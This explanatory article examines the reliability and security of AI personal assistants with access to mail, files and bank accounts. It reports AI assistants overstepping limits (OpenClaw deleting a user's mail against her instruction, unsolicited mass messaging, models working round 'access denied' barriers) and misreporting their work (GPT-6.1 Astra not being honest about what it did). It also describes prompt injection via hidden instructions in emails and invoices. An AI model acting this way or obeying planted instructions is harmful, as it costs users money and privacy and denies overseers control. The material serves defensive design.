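# Reliability engineering for AI personal assistants with access to private files, messages and accounts

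## What a personal assistant can reach and do

An AI personal assistant is a large language model and the software that lets it read a person's data and act through that person's accounts. The model itself takes in and produces text. The software turns some of that output into actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, moving a file or submitting a payment. OpenClaw, the open-source program that did much to popularise the idea, first appeared in November 2025. Within a year, Meta and OpenAI were offering their own assistants to the public.

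The example from here on is a small request from a user: "Archive my old newsletters and pay the plumber's invoice, it's somewhere in my email." Archiving is easy to reverse because the messages stay in the mailbox, but the payment may not be. The assistant needs a surprising amount of access to do either.

### The working loop

Nearly every assistant of this kind runs the same cycle.

1. The software fills the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. At the start it holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request.
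2. The model produces text in response. This may be a message for the user, or it may be a tool call: a structured request such as "search mail for newsletters older than 90 days".
3. Ordinary software reads the tool call and, if no rule blocks it, executes it. The model itself never touches the mailbox.
4. The result comes back as text, say a list of 200 senders and subject lines, and the software adds it to the context window.
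5. The software runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call.

Archiving the newsletters and handling the invoice might take about a dozen turns: the assistant searches, archives a batch, searches again, opens the plumber's message, opens the attached PDF, looks up the account number, prepares the payment, and reports back.

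Step 3 matters because software outside the model can refuse an action at that point. Step 4 matters because the plumber's email enters the same stream of text as the user's request. Developers can label which is which, but the model is only trained to follow those labels and may not always do so. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text in an email, file or web page as if it were an instruction from the user.

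### Connectors, tokens and the permissions the task needs

A connector is the link between the assistant and one service, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a bank. To set one up, the user typically signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of requested permissions. The service then issues an access token, a credential that lets software use the account without the password. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. The assistant's software attaches the token to every request, and the service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation.

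Where no connector exists, the assistant can use a web browser and sign in as the user. This is cruder than using a connector because a signed-in browser session usually has no scope, so the assistant can do almost anything on that site that the user can.

For the running task, the full list of permissions looks like this.

| Permission | What the task uses it for | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
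| Search and read mail | Finding the newsletters and the invoice | Reading every other message, password resets included |
| Change mail | Moving newsletters to the archive | Hiding any message, and often deleting it |
| Open attachments and files | Reading the amount and account number on the invoice | Reading other documents in the same storage |
| Read bank balances and past payments | Checking funds, and comparing the account number with last year's | Collecting a picture of the user's finances |
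| Start a payment | Paying the plumber | Paying anybody, up to the bank's limit |
| Use a saved login or card | Signing in to the bank or to a payment page | Acting as the user on that site |
| Send mail (optional) | Telling the plumber that the money is on its way | Sending any content to any address |
| Write to long-term memory (optional) | Noting that the invoice is settled | Carrying a wrong detail into later tasks |

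Some of this access is hard to remove. The assistant cannot find the old newsletters without also looking through other mail. Permission to send is easier to withhold, and Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a user letting the company's assistant read email but not send it. Even without that permission, information can still leave the account by other routes. A bank transfer, for example, usually has a reference field that carries text to whoever receives the money.

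### Memory, compaction and work in the background

The context window empties when a session ends, so products add long-term memory, in which the software saves notes outside the model and inserts them into later sessions. This lets an assistant recall a plumber's name, for example, but it can also preserve errors. If the software saves an account number from a forged invoice, payment for the next genuine bill may go to the forger. Users' control over these notes varies. Meta lets Muse users view and edit them, while Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that owners of OpenAI's assistant cannot delete individual memories and must delete the whole assistant to clear them.

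Within a session, by contrast, the assistant can lose instructions it still needs. Long jobs fill the context window, and the software makes room by compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Suppose the user asked the assistant to archive old newsletters and added "leave anything from the school alone". Two hundred newsletters later, the summary might read "archiving old newsletters, invoice still to pay". It omits the instruction about the school, and nothing in the remaining text shows that anything is missing.

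Assistants can also run without being asked, either on a schedule or in response to an event. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that begin when something changes in a connected app. Muse can review a connected mailbox unprompted and flag what looks important. This is convenient, but if new mail triggers a run, anyone who knows the user's email address can start one.

### The products in late 2026

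OpenClaw is a free program that runs on the user's own machine. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, and it took its present name on 30 January 2026. Users write to it through messaging services such as Signal, Telegram or Discord, and it passes text to an outside model, which may be Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. It can connect to email, calendars, messaging platforms and much else, depending on what the user sets up. Unless the model also runs on the user's machine, the content of the email is sent to the model's provider. By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, but a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, and there is no central service with user accounts to count. Version 2.0, which is simpler to install, came out on 30 August.

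Meta's Muse, the assistant with mass use, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and runs in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's assistant has its own virtual machine (a software-defined computer isolated from the others), with a browser and storage for the user's data and credentials. Muse connects to services including Meta's own apps, Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health. It can also write its own connections to any service with a public programming interface, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

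Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's October earnings call that more than 10 million people had started using Muse, which was then available only in the US and Canada, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that he put daily use at around 25 per cent of users, or about 2.5 million people a day if that share applies to everyone who ever started. The user total and the daily share are Meta's own figures. Shopping was the most common use. Muse became available in the UK in November.

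OpenAI introduced its "dots" on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, separate from the user's device unless the user chooses to connect it, according to The Indian Express. At launch, dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps. By early December, they could connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Access began with the more expensive plans, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* gives a starting price of $100 a month for Pro subscriptions. On 2 December, OpenAI began opening dots to its $20 Plus tier and to eligible subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to RTTNews, but certainly far fewer have a dot.

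Users text or phone Instinct, an assistant from the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology, without needing a separate app. IBTimes Australia's *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* describes it as connecting to a person's apps and devices to book flights, reserve tables and follow up on email. On 28 September it announced a $1 billion funding round at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟* cites a summer figure of just over 100,000 users from the data firm Dealroom. As of 22 November there was no newer official total, and new users were still joining by invitation or waiting list.

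Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok Bot a few weeks before OpenAI released dots, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. The article treats Grok Bot as a direct rival to dots but gives no usage figures for it. Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Autopilot compete in the same market.

Where the assistant runs affects what it can reach. A program on the user's own computer may be able to reach everything the user's login opens, including family photographs and browser sessions, unless someone restricts it. A cloud assistant starts with an empty machine and reaches only what the user connects, but the vendor's servers then hold the credentials. Outside services can also block an assistant. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, citing security and user experience, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You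 Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*.

### Reliability and security

Reliability and security require different calculations. An assistant is reliable if it does what the user asked every time, and secure if it withstands an adversary who is trying to make it do something else.

A hypothetical assistant that sorts each message correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37 per cent chance (0.995<sup>200</sup>) of sorting 200 messages without a mistake. Developers can improve those odds by collecting ordinary mail, measuring the error rate on it and reducing that rate.

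An attacker can write a message, test it on his own copy of the product, and send variants until one works. An assistant that handles 99 per cent of hostile messages correctly would look excellent on a reliability chart, but if the tries are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once.

Both problems nonetheless arise from the same broad access. Suppose an assistant has permission to start payments and uses it to pay a plumber. If the model gets a digit of the account number wrong, the assistant may pay a stranger. If a fraudster has sent a convincing copy of the invoice with his own account number, it may pay the fraudster. In each case the bank receives a well-formed request with a valid token, within the token's scope, and has little reason to treat one differently from another. Hed Kovetz, a security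 specialist whom CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* interviewed in October, had both failures in mind when he said that such assistants "could be taken advantage of or decide to go beyond the scope" of their instructions.

A limit on the permission itself, such as a cap on payments or a fixed list of payees, reduces the damage an assistant can do, whatever the cause. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but that improvement may not carry over to text designed to defeat it. However, a tight enough limit on payments also blocks legitimate ones, such as a plumber's bill.

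### Why people grant the access anyway

The case for giving assistants access is mostly that they can take over tedious work. Even Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design who ends up advising caution, calls the prospect of handing over his email "very appealing" in *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026), and complains that the flood of messages keeps pulling him away from interesting work. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent*, Muse found an unopened email from the reviewer's power company about checking his solar panels and offered to reply if he picked a date. A minute later he had a draft to approve. He noted that he no longer had to carry information between his inbox and a chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* relays OpenAI's own example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The dot spotted the missing invoice, prepared it and submitted it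 once the tester approved.

These are single cases, one of them chosen by a vendor, and they don't measure hours saved. But they show why the benefit grows with access. In both, the assistant was useful because it noticed something the user had overlooked, and it can only notice what it can read. Interruptions also reduce the time saved. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI promoted the December version of dots as "less likely to ask for permission you’ve already given".

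Personal assistants also make ordinary mistakes. Jason Yeh, an investor, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee, which he said he expected the company to cover. Meta concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though it expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. In a survey of 1,500 US consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, 58 per cent said they would not share passwords with any AI agent, and only 8 per cent would trust Meta with them. These figures somewhat overstate people's reluctance to use agents, since access tokens let software work without a password, and millions of people tried Muse anyway.

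Fowler objects to giving an assistant full access to email because a mailbox holds years of sensitive material and many other accounts reset their passwords through it. Anyone who controls the assistant may be able to take over those accounts too. Full access also combines what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private information, and a way to send data out. Fowler describes one person's workaround, in which the assistant has read-only access to the mail and no internet connection, and writes its proposed replies and actions to a plain text file for a human to review.

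For the running task, that arrangement would produce a list of newsletters to archive and a note of what the plumber is owed. The user would still have to archive the messages and pay the plumber themselves. Fowler accepts that this is far less capable than full access, but thinks the limitation may be necessary to give attackers less to target.

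## Errors without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue wanted OpenClaw only to make suggestions, much like the arrangement Fowler describes. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She made the request in a chat message, but OpenClaw still had permission to change her mailbox. No attacker was involved in what followed.

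### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue had run OpenClaw for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, and it had worked well. She then told it to look at her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The real inbox was much larger. The conversation outgrew the context window, and the software compacted it. The assistant then began trashing and archiving hundreds of messages in bulk without showing her a plan. Yue tried to stop it from her phone but could not, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and killed all the processes, which stopped it.

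Yue's own diagnosis, that compaction lost her instruction, is plausible. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* notes that OpenClaw's documentation describes the summarising step and that other users have complained of losing days of context to it. But her posts and screenshots show only that she gave the instruction, that the assistant later acted against it, and that she couldn't stop it remotely. The Daily Star states as fact that the summary omitted her rule, but neither article reproduces the summary, which would be the evidence. Yue was more careful when someone on X suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame. She answered that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, might have missed something, and hadn't figured that part out yet.

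The assistant's confession doesn't show whether it lost Yue's instruction or ignored it, either. Yue asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If compaction had removed the instruction from the context window, the assistant had nothing to remember. But her question restated the rule, and a model can write a fluent apology from the question alone. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the assistant as ignoring her rule, but the entry's text is AI-generated, so it adds no independent evidence.

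The right repair depends on the cause. If compaction dropped the rule, the software could leave the user's restrictions out of the summary and reinsert them word for word after each compaction. If the rule was still there and the model didn't follow it, reinserting it might not help. The assistant promised Yue that it would save a "hard rule" about approval in its long-term memory, which might fail for the same reason. Withholding permission to delete would have protected her mail in either case.

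### Six kinds of error

Losing an instruction is only one way an assistant can go wrong without an attacker. It could make at least six such errors in handling the request to archive newsletters and pay the plumber.

| Error | How it could happen in the running task |
|---|---|
| Lost instruction | The user said to leave the school's mail alone. After compaction, the assistant archives it. |
| Wrong object | The plumber and the user's landlord are both named Bob. The assistant pays the landlord. |
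| Wrong parameter | The assistant picks the right Bob but pays 1,840 instead of 184. |
| Invented fact | The PDF won't open, and the assistant supplies a plausible amount. |
| Action beyond the request | The assistant finds an electricity bill nearby and pays that too. |
| Duplicate after a retry | The bank's reply gets lost, and the assistant sends the payment again. |

The two Bobs are easy to confuse, and only someone who knows which one fixed the boiler can see the mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested the model behind dots, describes tests for this kind of error. They use simulated email, messaging and sales applications with ambiguous instructions, similar items and complicated permissions, and every task can be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes at an overall rate of 3.4 per cent, against 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6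 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both models had their highest rates for unauthorised transactions, at 6.8 and 38 per cent respectively. When OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user, the overall rates fell to 3.0 and 8.0 per cent.

OpenAI deliberately made those tasks hard, so the figures don't predict how often a dot will pay the wrong Bob, but they suggest that the newer model is much more careful. On another internal benchmark, OpenAI reports that Astra had 89 per cent fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 per cent fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These relative reductions don't show how often unintended outcomes occurred, and OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

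Wrong parameters are common where money is involved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent rule violation for every model. Ordinary code can catch some of these errors, for instance by comparing the amount in the tool call with the total on the invoice.

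Invented facts do the most damage when they concern the assistant's own work, because a user who reads that a bill was paid stops checking. In one OpenAI test, the model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol's closing message did not acknowledge the problem in 77.8 per cent of runs. For Astra, the figure was 1.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting and between 2.5 and 3.3 per cent when OpenAI gave it a simulated time budget to imitate how dots work. Muse's invented balances, discussed under permissions, are also errors of this kind.

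An assistant's unrequested actions can be very public. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, let OpenClaw use his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Daily Star. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, made without the user's confirmation. Such errors often come from persistence. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model meets a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

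Duplicate payments predate language models. A request can reach the bank and take effect while the reply gets lost, so the sender sees a timeout and can't tell whether the money has moved. Payment systems commonly prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to a request and repeats on any retry. The bank recognises the label and doesn't pay twice. The key has to stay the same across retries, which is a reason to let the connector generate it instead of the model. An assistant that pays through a web page may have no such key, so after a timeout it is safest for the assistant to check the list of recent payments before doing anything else.

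### How small error rates add up

Mistakes build up over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 0.999 per step, or one mistake in 1,000 steps, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.95, so about one task in twenty fails. Raising the task's success rate to 99 per cent would take a success rate of about 0.9998 per step, or one mistake in 5,000.

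Errors also accumulate across tasks. Someone who gives an assistant two tasks a day will have given it about 600 after ten months. If the assistant has a 0.99 chance of completing each task correctly, the expected number of failures is 600 × 0.01 = 6, and the chance of having none is 0.99<sup>600</sup>, about a quarter of one per cent. Six failures in ten months would probably be tolerable if each left a newsletter in the inbox, but not if each was a wrong payment.

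Independence here means that a failure at one step doesn't change the probability of failure at the others. The 0.95 and the quarter of one per cent are correct only if errors are independent, and real errors are usually linked. The expected six failures hold either way, because expected values add up whether or not the events are linked. If an assistant wrongly deleted each of 500 messages with an independent probability of one per cent, it would delete about five. In Yue's case, an extreme example of linked errors, OpenClaw trashed or archived hundreds, because whatever made it act without approval on one message applied to the next one as well. For the same average error rate, this clustering produces more clean runs than the formula predicts, but makes the bad runs much worse.

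A mistake at one step doesn't always make the task fail. An assistant that rereads an invoice before paying it may catch a digit it misread earlier. But an error saved in long-term memory can make later tasks fail too.

OpenAI gave dots an initial task, then five or ten related tasks in the same environment, then a final one. The assistant's authority often changed between tasks without anyone explicitly saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6 per cent of samples for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, when there were five intervening tasks, and 19.7 per cent when there were ten. It saw no severe violations in either setting.

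The rate would rise with the number of tasks even if each task carried the same independent risk. A rate of 8.6 per cent over seven tasks implies a risk of about 1.3 per cent per task, which would give about 14 per cent over twelve tasks. The observed rate was higher, at 19.7 per cent. The gap may be chance, but it is what one would expect if old material builds up in the context window and makes boundaries harder to keep. More time to reason seems to help, since results in the longer setting improved when OpenAI set explicit reasoning budgets.

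### Measuring repeated success

Running each task once doesn't show whether an assistant always fails on the same few tasks or occasionally fails on any of them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that does, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programming benchmarks had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not tasks where the user can't run several attempts and keep the best one.

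To estimate pass^k for one task, run it *n* times, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains successes only:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose an assistant handles the plumber's invoice correctly in 8 of 10 trials, and we want to estimate its chance of handling four monthly invoices in a row. C(8,4) is 70 and C(10,4) is 210, so the estimate is 1/3. Drawing four trials one at a time without replacement gives the same result, 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7. Calculating 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41 instead gives an estimate that is too high on average, because 0.8 is itself an estimate from ten trials, and taking the fourth power adds more to the result when that estimate is too high than it subtracts when the estimate is too low. The same assistant's pass@4 is 1, because it failed only twice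 and any four of the ten trials must therefore include a success.

τ-bench itself simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the model under test has tools for reading and changing a database, along with a written policy to follow. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the one correct final state, and checks that the replies contained the necessary information. This is a neat way to score an assistant, because it doesn't matter which route the conversation took.

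The original results are too old to show what current models can do, but they illustrate the measure. GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or about 2 per cent. So GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This is better for users than a 61 per cent chance of success on every task, because they can learn which tasks to hand over.

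Yao and colleagues point out that a model can issue a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still get full marks if the database ends up correct. This gap in the scoring matters a great deal for personal assistants, because one that paid the correct invoice without asking would pass. A later check found errors in the answer key for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also operate tools. Personal assistants share this complication, since the user may be tidying the same inbox from a phone.

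### Whether newer models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton examined whether reliability has improved along with accuracy in GPT-4o's successors, which score far higher on most benchmarks. They defined twelve metrics in four categories borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Heading | What the metrics compare | Method |
|---|---|---|
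| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Performance with failing tools, with changed data formats and with reworded requests | Faults injected with 20 per cent probability; altered tool interfaces; five paraphrases of each request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a combined score (the Brier score) | The model rates its own confidence after finishing |
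| Safety | How often the model breaks a rule, and how badly | Another language model reviews the run |

The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and handling files.

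Overall reliability improved only a little over those 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. A model that could solve a task often failed it on another try, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k remained large. Models used similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can tackle a task in more ways.

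Most models handled failing tools and shuffled data well, but some did noticeably worse when the request was merely reworded. Handling rewording matters more for a personal assistant, because people phrase the same request differently from month to month, and "settle up with the plumber" should work as well as "pay the plumber's invoice".

Calibration improved noticeably. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination, which measures whether a model gives higher confidence to the tasks it got right than to the ones it got wrong, improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some got worse. A model that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and is right on 80 per cent of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination. An assistant that is supposed to ask the user only when it is unsure depends on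 discrimination, so this result is a concern for designs that let the model decide when to ask. Recent models had far fewer safety violations, and few severe ones.

The researchers designed their metrics to be separate from accuracy, which has some strange effects. They score outcome consistency for a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, while an assistant that fails all ten runs gets a perfect 1. A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every task would score about 0.96 even if nobody had worked on consistency. High enough accuracy would therefore produce consistency, and the headline finding describes models that have not reached that level. The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, a single software set-up for each, and a language model to judge safety. The paper predates GPT-6 Astra, but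 it compares three developers' models under the same conditions, which no developer's report on its own model does.

The researchers also argue that an assistant that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Much the same model could quite safely propose deletions for Yue to approve.

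### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Reliability can also fall from one version to the next. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing errors of the sort described above. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. She told the BBC that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes acted without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* relays from The Wall Street Journal that the model could continue a task without asking and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

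The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the work is finished. Jain described a trade-off between the two. Suppose the PDF of the plumber's invoice won't open. A lazy assistant says so and gives up, while a persistent one searches the other folders and may then sign in to the plumber's customer portal with a saved password that nobody told it to use. Training that rewards finishing the task encourages both the search and the sign-in, but only the sign-in is a problem.

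Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played the matter down, calling the model "a little bit worse on a few of the evals", CBS News reported. None of these statements includes a score, and outsiders can't test a model that OpenAI never released, so it is hard to say how much worse it was. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) relays claims about professional work, efficiency and following directions in documents, but gives no figures on staying within scope.

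### Testing in stages

Yue went straight from a toy inbox to her real one. A more cautious approach has several stages in between, each adding some part of real use while keeping the possible damage small. For a personal assistant, the sensible order is simulated accounts, realistic volumes of data, a read-only trial on a real account, and then release to a limited group.

Developers can test an assistant in a simulated account, much as τ-bench does. For the running task, a developer would fill a mailbox with newsletters, school notices, an unpaid invoice from the plumber, last year's paid invoice and mail from a second Bob. The developer knows the correct final state in advance: the old newsletters are in the archive, everything else is where it was, and one payment of the right amount has gone to the right account. The developer resets the mailbox, runs the task ten or more times and computes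 pass^k. The test bank should sometimes process a payment and then withhold its reply, since the duplicate payment won't occur otherwise. The test also has to check the sequence of actions, because τ-bench's scoring would not detect a missing confirmation.

OpenAI changes the rules partway through some of its simulations, for example by revoking a permission while a dot is working. Dots passed 45 of 49 such episodes, and the other four were somewhat ambiguous. They passed all 17 episodes in which a permission explicitly changed, which is encouraging, but 17 is a small sample. An assistant that failed 16 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 17 independent trials. Ruling out a failure rate of one per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 trials without a failure. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in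 other settings.

The second stage needs a simulated mailbox with as many messages as a real user has, including the same long threads and large attachments, and each run has to continue until compaction has happened several times. More trials on the toy inbox would not have helped Yue, because a thousand runs could all have stayed within the context window. The tester gives a restriction at the start, such as leaving the school's mail alone, and checks whether the assistant still follows it at the end. If Yue's diagnosis is right, this test would have exposed the fault. It costs more than the others because the model has to process so much text on every run, which may be why people skip it.

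Simulated mail is still less messy than real mail. In a read-only trial, the assistant works on a real account with an access token that only allows reading. It lists what it would archive and whom it would pay, and the user compares the list with what they actually do. This catches problems no tester thought of, such as the second Bob, but not errors that arise only when an action takes effect, such as the repeated payment. The assistant also still sees private data, so the trial protects the mailbox from changes but doesn't necessarily keep its contents private. Yue was in effect running a read-only trial, but she relied on her instruction alone to keep it read-only. Ordinary users are unlikely to build a simulated bank, but they can run a trial with a read-only token for a week or two if the product offers one.

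In the last stage, a small group uses the assistant for real tasks, ideally with low payment limits and with actions that the user can undo. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot into production, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. AI companies already release models gradually, though not always for this reason. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users in the following days, and OpenAI's main worry was the model's ability to break into computer systems.

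A pilot with a small group of users is likely to miss rare errors. If an assistant makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a pilot of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of producing none. Meta's figures for Muse suggest 2.5 million users a day, who at one task each would encounter about 250 such mistakes daily. A successful pilot is therefore not enough reason to remove the limits on payments and deletions, and the vendor needs a way for users to report mistakes and for engineers to find the cause. The assistant also needs to be retested in the simulated mailbox whenever its model changes, since a newer model can be less reliable. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its permissions than the older version.

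## Hostile instructions in messages, files and web pages

An assistant that handles every honest message correctly can still fail when somebody writes a message to mislead it. The attacker needs only the user's address, not access to the mailbox, because the assistant will read what he sends.

### Why the model may obey a stranger

Suppose the email with the plumber's invoice also contains a sentence telling AI assistants to forward other mail to an outside address. When the assistant opens the email, its text is added to the context window alongside the user's request. If the model treats the extra sentence as part of the job, it makes one tool call to find the mail and another to send it. Both calls are well formed and within the access token's scope, so the mail is sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may open a system without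 establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

The model is vulnerable because it receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, and ordinary language has no fixed format to check an incoming message against (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Labels around the plumber's email don't solve this, because they are more text in the same sequence.

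Invoices make hostile instructions harder to handle, because an invoice is a stranger's request to send money to a particular account, and the user wants the assistant to comply. An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email could not pay invoices. The model has to recognize that the user's request covers paying the plumber but not forwarding mail. A forged invoice may contain no instruction to the assistant, only the wrong account number, so a model that never fell for prompt injection could still pay a fraudster.

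The sender can also hide the instruction from the user. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) relays findings from the security company Barracuda about phishing emails with one message for the human and another for the assistant. The senders concealed the second message with invisible styling, comments in the email's code, encoded text or zero-width characters. One email contained an instruction for a summarising assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a vendor's payment details. Arntz doesn't report that anyone lost money to it. Hidden text works only if the assistant's software passes it to the model.

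In 2025 IBM researchers found the same gap in a programming assistant. Reviewers saw the formatted page, where the hidden text did not appear, while the model received the raw version, which included it (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison advises users to avoid giving one assistant all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that gets it to collect private data and send it to the attacker. The third part is the easiest to overlook, since an assistant can send out stolen text just by loading an image whose web address contains it. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the way data was sent out, but people who combine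 tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

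Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it also covers actions that reveal nothing to the attacker, such as a payment or a deletion. According to Meta, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

The plumber task needs all three, so something has to give.

| Property restricted | How the task would work | Problem |
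|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | It can't sort newsletters from unknown senders, and a criminal who controls the plumber's mailbox still gets through |
| B | The assistant has no access to the mailbox or the bank | It can't find the invoice |
| C | The assistant prepares the archiving and the payment, and the user confirms them | The user has to be there and has to check |

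Only the last arrangement leaves the assistant very useful. Archiving a message also changes state, so under a strict reading of the rule the user would have to confirm that too. A developer might exempt archiving because the user can undo it, but an attacker could then get the assistant to archive the bank's fraud warning before anyone reads it.

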